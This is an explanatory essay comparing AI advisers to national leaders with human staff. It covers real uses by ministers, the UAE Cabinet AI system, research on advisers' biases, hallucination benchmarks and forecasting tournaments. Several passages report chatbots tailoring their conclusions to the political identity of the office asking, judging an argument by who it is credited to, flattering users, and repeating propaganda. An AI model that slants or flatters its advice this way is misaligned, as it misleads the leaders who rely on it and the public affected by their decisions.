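# Would AI advisers to national leaders be more reliable and dispassionate than human staff, and how much would they influence decisions?

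## What is an AI adviser to a national leader, and who uses one already?

An AI adviser to a national leader is an AI system whose output informs the leader's decisions, whether the leader reads it directly or gets it through staff. Today these systems are mostly chatbots or tools built on the same technology. Several heads of government and ministers have said publicly that they use them. Governments have also bought or built them for their officials, and the United Arab Emirates has given one a formal role in its Cabinet's work.

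Supporters point out that an AI adviser can read more than any staff and has no career to protect. Sceptics answer that it can be inconsistent, flattering or slanted, and that a leader may not notice how much a fluent answer has influenced them. Both arguments depend on which parts of an adviser's job the AI takes over.

### What an adviser does

When a leader learns that a neighbouring state has moved troops towards the border, advisers have five tasks. They gather information, such as how many troops moved, when they moved and what the neighbour's government has said about it. They judge which reports to believe and whether those reports point to an exercise or an attack. They set out options, such as protesting, reinforcing the border, telephoning the other leader or waiting, with the likely drawbacks of each. They recommend a course, and they tell the leader if the plan he or she already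 prefers is a mistake. In a human staff, different people usually do these tasks, and the objection is left to whoever is willing to take the risk of raising it.

A system that only summarises documents still counts as an adviser, because it chooses which facts reach the leader. A leader can easily see and reject a recommendation, but will find it much harder to see what a one-page brief has left out, and cannot ask about a fact they never hear of. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines that the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in August 2026, similarly covers any chatbot use in which the selection of material, the framing of arguments or the emphasis on particular ideas might influence a decision.

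### Why the same model can answer differently

Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The user gives the model a prompt, which consists of the question and any background or instructions. The model builds its answer one piece at a time, and each piece is a word or part of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the prompt and everything it has produced so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. *ChatGPT in the Public Sector* (2023), an early guide for public servants, describes the chatbot's responses as based on statistics and probability.

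Suppose a leader asks a model for advice, and after the words "the evidence favours" the model gives "sanctions" a 55% chance of coming next and "talks" 45%. If the software picks the word according to those probabilities, about 45% of runs will go on to argue for talks, because each later word has to fit the earlier ones. Both answers will read equally well, and a leader who asks once will see only one of them. In practice, most repeated answers differ in wording but agree in substance, though the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

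The prompt is the other source of variation, and officials can skew the answers without meaning to. Guidance for civil servants often advises them to add context, such as the name of the minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports small tests of the effect of such context. In one, a policy analyst asks a model to answer two emails about a hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports. The model's reply to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its reply to Merz's was that the evidence favoured caution, each with "medium" confidence. The emails also differed in the worries their senders expressed, but those worries were not evidence about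 the effects of regulation.

In a second, cleaner test, the researchers asked the model to rate the strength of a short argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1, and changed only the organisation credited with it. The argument scored 0.78 when credited to an economic institute at ETH Zurich and 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation. According to the model's explanation, the second score was lower because the foundation normally opposes nuclear power, which made the attribution implausible. Many people would instead give extra credit to an argument that had won over an opponent. AlgorithmWatch stresses that such reversals did not occur in every case and that its tests do not measure how often they happen. The tests do show that an official can change the advice with a detail that looks like routine background.

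### Three positions an AI adviser can hold

A leader can question a chatbot alone, or staff can use a language model when preparing the papers the leader reads. A government can also make the system a recognised participant in meetings, with a known role and output that everyone present receives.

| Position | Tasks it performs | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot the leader questions alone | Any of the five, but only those the leader asks for; it may object if the leader invites it to | The leader |
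| Tool staff use for briefings | Mostly gathering and summarising, sometimes drafting options; people still judge, recommend and object | Staff see the original; the leader sees an edited paper |
| Recognised participant in meetings | Analysing proposals, assessing their effects and recommending | Everyone in the meeting |

The last column matters because it determines who can catch a mistake. When a leader uses a chatbot alone, no colleague checks its answers. An official who uses one to prepare a briefing can check its answer, but the leader may not know which sentences came from a model and so cannot discount them. When an AI makes a recommendation in a meeting, anyone there can dispute it, but an error reaches every minister at once.

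### Leaders and ministers who ask for themselves

The best-known case is Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. In an interview published by the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* on 3 August 2025, he said that he used AI tools quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion" (translated by Thanh Danh, 2025, in *AI in government?*). For example, he asks what others have done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He was therefore using the chatbot for two of an adviser's five tasks, providing information and raising objections. However, he had to ask for the objections, whereas a human adviser can raise a problem that the leader did not think to ask about.

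Euronews named the tools as ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. In its report, Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelson, said that no security-sensitive information went to these platforms and that their use was limited to general analyses and preliminary assessments. Virginia Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that a chatbot only paraphrases views from its training, and that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence. Samuelson's assurance about sensitive information does not address her objection.

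In March 2025, after a freedom of information request, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released a transcript of everything its Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT in his official capacity. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Two ask which podcasts he should appear on, and four ask for explanations of digital inclusion (twice), antimatter and "quantum". The requests for explanations fit Kyle's description of ChatGPT as "a very good tutor", which Eastern Eye quoted.

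Kyle's remaining question, why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, was closer to policy. The answer gave ten reasons, none with a source, and then listed "possible solutions" he had not asked for, including government grants and subsidies. The two questions on digital inclusion were worded almost identically but got different answers. One answer listed accessible design for people with disabilities among five key elements and the other did not mention disability, though the difference mattered little in this case.

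Kyle appears to have been an exception. DSIT stated in a later release that no other minister in the department had used ChatGPT officially. In June 2026 Tech.eu reported a further disclosure that neither Liz Kendall, who succeeded him in September 2025, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used any chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts. A government spokesperson confirmed this and added that the government was using "a range of AI tools to support the work that they direct". Both ministers use AI privately, and Narayan reportedly uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. The disclosures therefore cover only ministers' own use of chatbots for official business, not their private use or the tools their staff use.

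The line between private and official use can be thin, as it is for Karsten Wildberger, Germany's Digital Minister. He told the weekly *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the result and starts again, usually for four or five rounds. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. Yet the ministry confirmed to *Die Zeit* that AI had helped to produce some of his texts, including guest articles and at least one speech to the German parliament, as Ernst reported in *German Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger used AI to write speeches*. The two answers are hard to reconcile unless "function" has a very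 narrow meaning. Wildberger has also described his working method more fully than any of the other politicians here. His use goes well beyond looking things up, because the model proposes ideas and an order for them while his own view is still forming.

Other leaders have said less about their use of AI. Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to the specific wording. He did not name the tool. South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung cited Google's Gemini in a public dispute, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

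### Tools that feed the briefings

A leader who never uses a chatbot may still read a lot of text written by one. Britain's Redbox, a tool the government built on commercial language models, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become freely available to many departments. AlgorithmWatch reported in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office was moving to Gemini and the Ministry of Justice was giving ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. Switzerland has been testing GovGPT, which is built on a model from Meta, and the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have their own tools. These in-house systems research and summarise like ordinary chatbots but have tighter data security, and some can present the result as a Cabinet note.

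A US Senate memo of March 2026 cleared Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work. Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools* quotes the memo as listing "preparing talking points and briefing material" among Copilot's uses. Senators are not national leaders, but the memo is unusually explicit that AI output goes into briefings.

None of this shows how much of any particular briefing came from a model. Registers and memos record which tools officials may use, but the prompts almost never become public. After the release of Kyle's transcript, the British government rejected broader requests of the same kind as "vexatious". Outsiders know least about this position, though it is probably the most common of the three.

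### Systems with a seat in the room

Romania was the first country to call an AI system a government adviser. On 1 March 2023 Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă opened a government meeting by presenting ION, an "honorary adviser" in the form of a mirror-like surface that displays text and sometimes a face. At the launch, which Euronews (2023) covered, a synthetic voice said, "My role is now to represent you, like a mirror." *PM Ciuca publicly introduces ION, the first honorary government advisor* (Mirea, 2023) describes its task as collecting citizens' opinions and wishes and relaying them to the government. According to OECD's *ION* (2025), the system takes messages from an online platform and from visitors to the mirror, scans social media, sorts the material into topics and measures the sentiment. ION gathered information and did some basic sorting, but it was not meant to set out options, make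 recommendations or raise objections, so it offers no evidence on whether AI gives good policy advice. Malaysia's PMX.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot modelled on Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and launched in July 2026, has a similar function. According to *PM Anwar Ibrahim Launches PMX.AI WhatsApp Chatbot*, Anwar and his team will analyse the chats to gauge public sentiment and inform policy.

The United Arab Emirates has gone much further. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities from January 2026, analysing their decisions in real time and giving technical advice. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Dubai Media Office's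 *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised AI assistants estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system will connect new topics to past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject.

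On paper, the Emirati system performs four of the five tasks. The announcements do not mention the fifth, objecting, though an unfavourable impact assessment could serve as an objection. The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves that set has considerable influence over the advice. As for who decides, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in January 2026 that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). All of this information comes from the government and describes the system's purpose. It includes no example of a recommendation and no count of how many the ministers accepted.

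### What rests on anonymous or indirect evidence

Some of the more striking stories are less well supported. Later in 2026, the *Mail on Sunday* reported that a fellow train passenger had watched a Downing Street speechwriter use ChatGPT on a speech for Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The newspaper withheld the speechwriter's name at Downing Street's request. According to Enikos.gr's account of the story, *Σάλος στη Βρετανία*, the chatbot suggested an emotional passage about lost workers' clubs and choirs, and Burnham's speech mentioned both. The match is some evidence that the speechwriter used the suggestion, but clubs and choirs are familiar material for a Labour speech about lost industry, and the speechwriter may already have had them in mind.

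The American tariffs of April 2025 are a larger case in which it is also unclear whether officials used a chatbot. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the published rates and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, with warnings that it was simplistic. An economist working quickly could have arrived at it too, and AlgorithmWatch calls the inference that officials took it from a chatbot "admittedly unprovable".

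In the confirmed cases, Kristersson, Kyle and Wildberger have said what they ask AI, but none of them has pointed to a decision that the answers changed. Two questions remain. The first is whether an AI's advice would be more reliable and dispassionate than the advice leaders now get from people. More reliable means accurate more often and less variable when nothing relevant has changed, and more dispassionate means not swayed by emotion, personal stake or irrelevant wording. The second is how often a leader with an AI adviser would choose differently from the same leader without one.

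## How reliable and dispassionate are human advisers?

An AI adviser that makes mistakes may still make fewer than human staff do, so it should be compared with human advisers as they actually perform. Psychologists and political scientists have studied human advisers for decades and have good evidence on their overconfidence and hawkish leanings, but much less on how often they withhold information from leaders.

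### Bad news and divided loyalties

An official who warns that a favoured plan will fail takes a personal risk. After US Vice President Hubert Humphrey opposed escalation in Vietnam in 1965, President Lyndon Johnson excluded him from discussions of the war. Colleagues who see this have a reason to soften their own warnings. If a warning passes through four offices and someone in each tones it down slightly, the leader may hear very little of it, even though nobody has lied.

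Officials also defend their agencies. Students of bureaucracy say that "where you stand depends on where you sit," so a general will tend to see the case for force and a diplomat the case for talks.

*Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which more expert officials often withhold more evidence from leaders. Officials in the model hold evidence about how far policy should move from the status quo, which they can show to the leader or keep quiet, but cannot falsify. They want a smaller change than the leader does, but they earn a reward, such as future influence, if they hand the evidence over. A leader trusts competent officials more and so acts more boldly on what they reveal, which can give them a stronger reason to keep quiet.

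Suppose competent officials' evidence would lead the leader to make a change of 1.5, while mediocre officials' evidence would lead to a change of 1. Both groups want only a fifth of the change that their evidence justifies, which is 0.3 for the competent officials and 0.2 for the mediocre ones. If they stay silent, policy remains at 0. In the model, officials' dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the policy they want and the one they get. Compared with silence, disclosure raises dissatisfaction by 1.35 for the competent officials and by 0.60 for the mediocre ones. A reward that offsets 1 unit of dissatisfaction will therefore persuade only the mediocre officials to speak. Compulsory disclosure may not help, because competent officials who must reveal their findings may decide not to gather evidence.

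This is a theory of why officials withhold information, and it does not estimate how often they do. Withholding information is also not always bad for the country. In one example from Denisenko and colleagues, an ambassador hides what he knows about foreign corruption because he suspects that the president's team wants to use it against a political rival.

### Why a meeting may not catch the mistake

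Leaders usually consult several people, partly in the hope that one will notice another's error. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that a close-knit group can fail to do this because members value their agreement and their place in the group, so they keep doubts to themselves. Each then takes the others' silence for consent, and some members discourage dissenters from troubling the leader. Janis called this groupthink. His evidence came mostly from case studies of famous fiascos, and later laboratory tests have given the theory mixed support.

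A group can also fail because its members share the same biases. In *Hawkish Biases*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that the biases psychologists have documented mostly favour hawks, the advisers readier to use force. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, explained three of these biases in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022). People take more risks when they are losing, as gamblers do when they double their bets. The more an action hurts them, the more likely they are to think it was deliberate. They also undervalue a proposal because an opponent made it, which can lead a government to reject peace terms it would have offered itself.

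Overoptimism works in the same direction. In *Willing to War*, Hodder (2007) reports Renshon's view that planning for the Iraq war was too optimistic, with early claims that it would be a "cakewalk". However, Renshon did not think biases were the main cause of wars, and he gave ideology, values and material constraints important roles.

Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion removes these biases. They ran three large online experiments that compared individuals with groups. The groups were just as biased as individuals, and it made no significant difference whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. A real cabinet might do better, because it has embassy cables and professional staff that the online groups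 lacked. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that group discussion is enough to correct these biases.

### How well experts forecast

Advice about a crisis usually contains a forecast, such as how a neighbour will respond to sanctions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that these experts did barely better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. His later Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers and identified some very accurate "superforecasters", but its participants as a whole were overconfident. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time.

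Few of those people were government officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at military colleges, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

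Friedman graded each person with a Brier score, which squares the gap between each stated probability and the truth, then averages the results. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes make the score much worse. Anyone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew.

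The wording of questions also affected officials' estimates. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, so officials tended to believe whichever version they saw. They were not dispassionate in the sense of ignoring irrelevant wording.

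These were quick survey answers, and more considered work may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident, and smaller American studies that gave mixed results. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274 on average, which was better than the 0.291 of those who did not, but still worse than answering 50% every time.

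### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. President John F. Kennedy had discussed the plan with his advisers for weeks, and Janis used the decision to go ahead as his leading example of groupthink.

Several of the failings described above affected the Bay of Pigs decision. The CIA officials who had designed the operation, Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, were also its main advocates, and they kept it from the agency's intelligence analysts. Kennedy believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. That had been plausible at the original landing site, but the Bay of Pigs was some 80 miles from the mountains, across swamps, and nobody made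 this clear to him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had given the original plan a "fair chance" of success. The general who led their review later said this meant about three chances in ten, but nobody gave Kennedy that figure.

Some advisers also held back objections to the plan. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, objected in writing but said little in the meetings, and later blamed himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him not to press his doubts because the president had made up his mind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on a memo from his deputy opposing the plan.

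Janis relied heavily on the memoirs of Kennedy's aides, who had reason to be kind to him. Scholars using documents released later, including the psychologist Roderick Kramer, have disputed Janis's account. Kramer argued that Kennedy went ahead for political reasons. He had promised to be tough on Cuba, and cancelling the landing would have meant disbanding a force of angry exiles who were likely to talk. Kennedy had also heard objections from Schlesinger, in memos, and from Senator William Fulbright, who spoke against the invasion at a full meeting. Notes that Dulles left suggest that the planners were also reticent because they expected Kennedy to send in American forces rather than let the operation fail. The case is therefore better evidence of an agency promoting its plan and withholding information than of groupthink, though Schlesinger's silence fits Janis's theory.

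### How advisers' views turn into decisions

A single fiasco is not enough to establish how much advisers usually matter. Political scientists have since collected records of 2,685 meetings, with 1,134 speakers in all, in which American presidents discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988. They wanted to know whether meetings with more hawks led to more aggressive decisions.

The researchers could not survey officials who had died, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from biographical details. They used Cold War surveys that asked members of the foreign policy elite about the use of force and recorded details such as their party, education and military service. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from those details, then applied it to the people in the meetings. They then identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, meaning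 anything from verbal threats to the use of force.

Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. When the researchers weighted advisers by how much they spoke, the predicted number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high for the most hawkish group as for the most dovish. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no systematic relationship with the decisions, but this result is weak because the data cover only eight presidents.

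Presidents choose whom to invite, and one who already wants a confrontation may call in the hawks. The researchers adjusted for the president in office and the topic of the meeting, and found a similar pattern in monthly data that did not depend on who attended. This makes it less likely that invitations explain the result, but only an experiment could rule that out. The tripling also compares two extremes, and replacing one adviser would normally have a much smaller effect. The estimates still suggest that a leader can get different advice on the same problem by changing advisers, though they do not show that the hawks' advice was worse.

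The records also suggest that open disagreement was common. In a sample of 258 meetings, 64% included some disagreement, and about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or advice.

### Choosing between a loyalist and an expert

A leader choosing advisers may find that the official who shares the leader's aims knows less than one who does not. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) works out when a leader should listen to each, and its answer is not a simple compromise between shared aims and knowledge.

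In the model, the leader chooses a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a reserve force to send to a border. Nobody knows the right number. The leader and each adviser privately receive a hint, either high or low, and a high hint is more likely when the right number is high. The expert's hint is as reliable as the leader's, and the loyalist's is less reliable. Both advisers may lie, and both want the leader to choose a number different from the right one. The expert's preferred number is further from the right one than the loyalist's.

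Suppose a leader consults only one expert, who wants the leader to choose a number 0.11 above the right one. If the leader's and the expert's hints are both low, an honest report leads the leader to choose 0.25, when the expert would like 0.36. A lie would raise the choice to 0.50, which is 0.14 higher than the expert wants. The honest report leaves the choice only 0.11 too low for the expert, so the expert tells the truth.

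Now suppose the leader adds a loyalist who is almost as well informed as the expert. Each report counts for less, because the leader is combining three hints instead of two. If all three are low, honesty leads to a choice of about 0.20, which is about 0.11 below the 0.31 the expert wants. A lie now moves the choice only to about 0.40, which is 0.09 too high. Lying gets the expert closer to the choice they want, so the leader loses honest advice from the best-informed adviser.

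The best choice of advisers therefore depends on how far the expert's aims are from the leader's. When the gap is small, the leader should consult both advisers, as long as doing so takes little time or effort. When it is moderate, the leader should consult only the expert. Once the gap exceeds 0.125, the expert would lie even as the only adviser, so the leader should consult the loyalist instead. The sequence is the same if the loyalist's weakness is that his hint often just repeats the leader's own.

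The result depends on advisers caring only about the decision in front of them. Migrow and colleagues expect that advisers who worried about their reputations would behave differently, because a leader could check one against another. Their historical examples are illustrations, and some don't fit closely. They present Boris Johnson's reliance on Dominic Cummings as a case of loyalty over competence and say Cummings had no policy experience, but he had spent several years as an adviser at Britain's Department for Education.

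### What human advisers do well

Some of the best human advice comes from knowing the person on the other side. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy doubted that negotiation would get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Thompson's insight was only part of the reason.

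Advisers also remember past dealings, including promises and grudges that nobody wrote down. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, partly for such experience, although the two administrations differed sharply over Iraq. But Elizabeth Saunders points out in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that experience can have negative as well as positive psychological effects on a group.

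Human advisers can also be held responsible. Dulles and Bissell both left the CIA within a year of the Bay of Pigs. An official who may lose a job over bad advice has a reason to check it, although fear of losing the job can also lead to the silence described earlier.

Finally, an adviser can resign. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed the April 1980 military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran and told Carter beforehand that he would resign even if it succeeded. Carter went ahead, the mission failed, eight servicemen died, and Vance resigned. He hadn't changed the decision, but a leader can't easily dismiss an objection as routine caution when an adviser is ready to resign over it.

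### Making advisers argue

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a way to use advisers' partiality instead of trying to remove it. Advisers who really favour different policies argue for them in front of the leader, who listens much as a judge would and then decides. Each advocate has a reason to find the facts that the others have left out. A senior official, usually the national security adviser, keeps the debate fair and brings in missing viewpoints, and should not push a policy of his or her own.

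George thought this needed three things: advocates roughly equal in information, staff, skill and influence; a leader who takes part and enforces the rules; and enough time for a proper debate. In the Bay of Pigs meetings the advocates were plainly unequal, since the CIA controlled most of the information and its critics had no staff studying the plan.

Multiple advocacy has drawbacks even when these conditions hold. Debate takes time that a leader may not have in a crisis, and it will not expose an error that all the advocates share. The model of Migrow and colleagues suggests that an expert may also be less honest when other advisers dilute his influence. George also warned against appointing a devil's advocate to stand in for real opposition. Johnson's advisers regularly heard Under Secretary of State George Ball argue against the war in Vietnam. Ball was sincere, but Johnson liked to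 call him his devil's advocate, and officials could tell themselves that they had considered the other side and continue as before.

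## Would an AI adviser be better informed, more accurate and more consistent?

The case in favour of an AI adviser rests on three premises:

1. The AI reads far more than any human staff could.
2. It weighs what it reads at least as well as skilled people do.
3. It applies one standard, so the same facts lead to the same advice every time.

If an AI adviser is better informed, more accurate and more consistent than human staff, its advice should be more reliable than theirs. But it could have some of these qualities and lack others. An adviser that reads everything will also read lies, and a consistent one may repeat the same wrong answer. In 2026, greater accuracy has the most evidence behind it, at least for forecasts of events a few months away.

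### What the AI can and cannot read

AI systems read more than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. To answer questions in one tournament, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Few foreign ministries could assign a qualified person to either task at short notice.

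An AI adviser appeals to diplomats mainly because it could draw on their archives. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, proposes that the US State Department build a system that uses decades of its own cables, along with treaty texts, intelligence reports and the foreign press. An official who joined the relevant desk two years ago will have read a tiny fraction of that material. Slunkin also quotes Nathaniel Fick, who was US ambassador for cyberspace in 2023 when he had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting and compared them with his department's. Fick found the two "qualitatively close enough to be scary". This was one person's impression of one set of notes, but ChatGPT had only public material to work with.

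Reliance on public material is also the main limit on the chatbots that leaders use today. Ulf Kristersson's office says it keeps sensitive information away from them. This protects secrets, but it means his second opinion comes from a chatbot without access to the intelligence. A government can avoid this problem by running a model on its own secure network.

An AI adviser would not have access to knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as Llewellyn Thompson's personal knowledge of Khrushchev. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments also keep some of their preferences private and deliberately misrepresent others. An AI that has read every speech a foreign leader ever gave may therefore learn what that leader wants people to believe rather than the leader's actual preferences.

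Some governments go further and publish falsehoods in bulk. Slunkin counts 3.6 million articles of Russian propaganda in 2024. He also reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. That figure dates from 2025 and covers claims the network had spread, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots in general, or the newest models, make errors. Human analysts also fall for planted stories, but a foreign intelligence service that learns how to fool one popular model can fool every office that uses it.

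### Invented facts

Language models also produce falsehoods of their own, which researchers call hallucinations. Because a model chooses likely next words, it can produce a plausible title for a report that doesn't exist.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in conversation. They prepared 950 opening questions on law, medicine, academic research and programming, and had another language model ask natural follow-ups. They told the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated checker then looked up and read the sources, and a claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, they checked for invented software instead. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed on about 30% of claims, compared with about 60% without web search.

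Many of the failures would get past a busy official. In one example, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and described them as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error. Mistakes also became more common later in a conversation, because the model built on its own earlier errors. This is a reason to be cautious about long exchanges like Karsten Wildberger's.

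A leader should expect less than 30% of an ordinary brief to be unsupported, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got as low as about 1% on an older test about well-documented topics. The study's checker was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of judgements about content. The 30% figure is more relevant when a leader asks about something few people have written about, such as a clause in an old border agreement.

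Newer models are better at admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and lets a model decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This means that Argon rarely gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, not that it got 96% of the questions right.

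Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Fable's was 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. By the same arithmetic, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Carbon's record is probably better for a leader. When an adviser admits to not knowing something, the leader can send someone to find out, but a confident false answer gives the leader no reason to check.

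An AI adviser is likely to be better informed than any human staff about matters of public record. But a leader's hardest decisions often depend on secrets and personal knowledge, where the staff still have the advantage.

### Forecasting against the best humans

Most advice contains a forecast, and forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. Forecasting tournaments are therefore the best available test of how well AI systems weigh evidence.

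The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing forecasting test. Its "market" questions come from platforms where people bet on or predict events, such as Polymarket, and software generates its "dataset" questions from databases of things like armed conflict and share prices. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of Tetlock's superforecasters. In an early round, reported in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that AI would catch up in about November 2026.

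Parity with superforecasters seems to have come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute announced it in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model assess their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions and slightly below them over all questions. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce an overall gap at least that large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that probability was about 15%.

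A test can fail to find a gap that exists. Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, reported that the superforecasters scored 69.3 on a July leaderboard and its own Foresight-v3 scored 67.7. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The difference is small but favours the humans.

The strongest objections come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The AI systems have since answered entirely different questions, and the institute compares the two by adjusting for question difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment adds that many questions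 reward looking up data about weather, sport or finance, and that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually match the humans by luck.

Another objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions did worse than they would have by copying that price. None reliably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A high score on these questions may therefore partly reflect the bettors' judgment, and a leader facing a secret crisis will have no market price to start from.

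Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Ten of its professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten AI forecasting programs, or bots, that did best on other questions. Selecting the bots this way prevents luck on the shared questions from affecting which ones are included. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

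On a yes-or-no question, a team's score depends on the probability it gave the actual outcome. Losing by 0.26 points is like giving that outcome a 49.87% chance when the other team gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had lost by 20 points, which is like giving it 41%. They closed almost all of that gap in about a year, but four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

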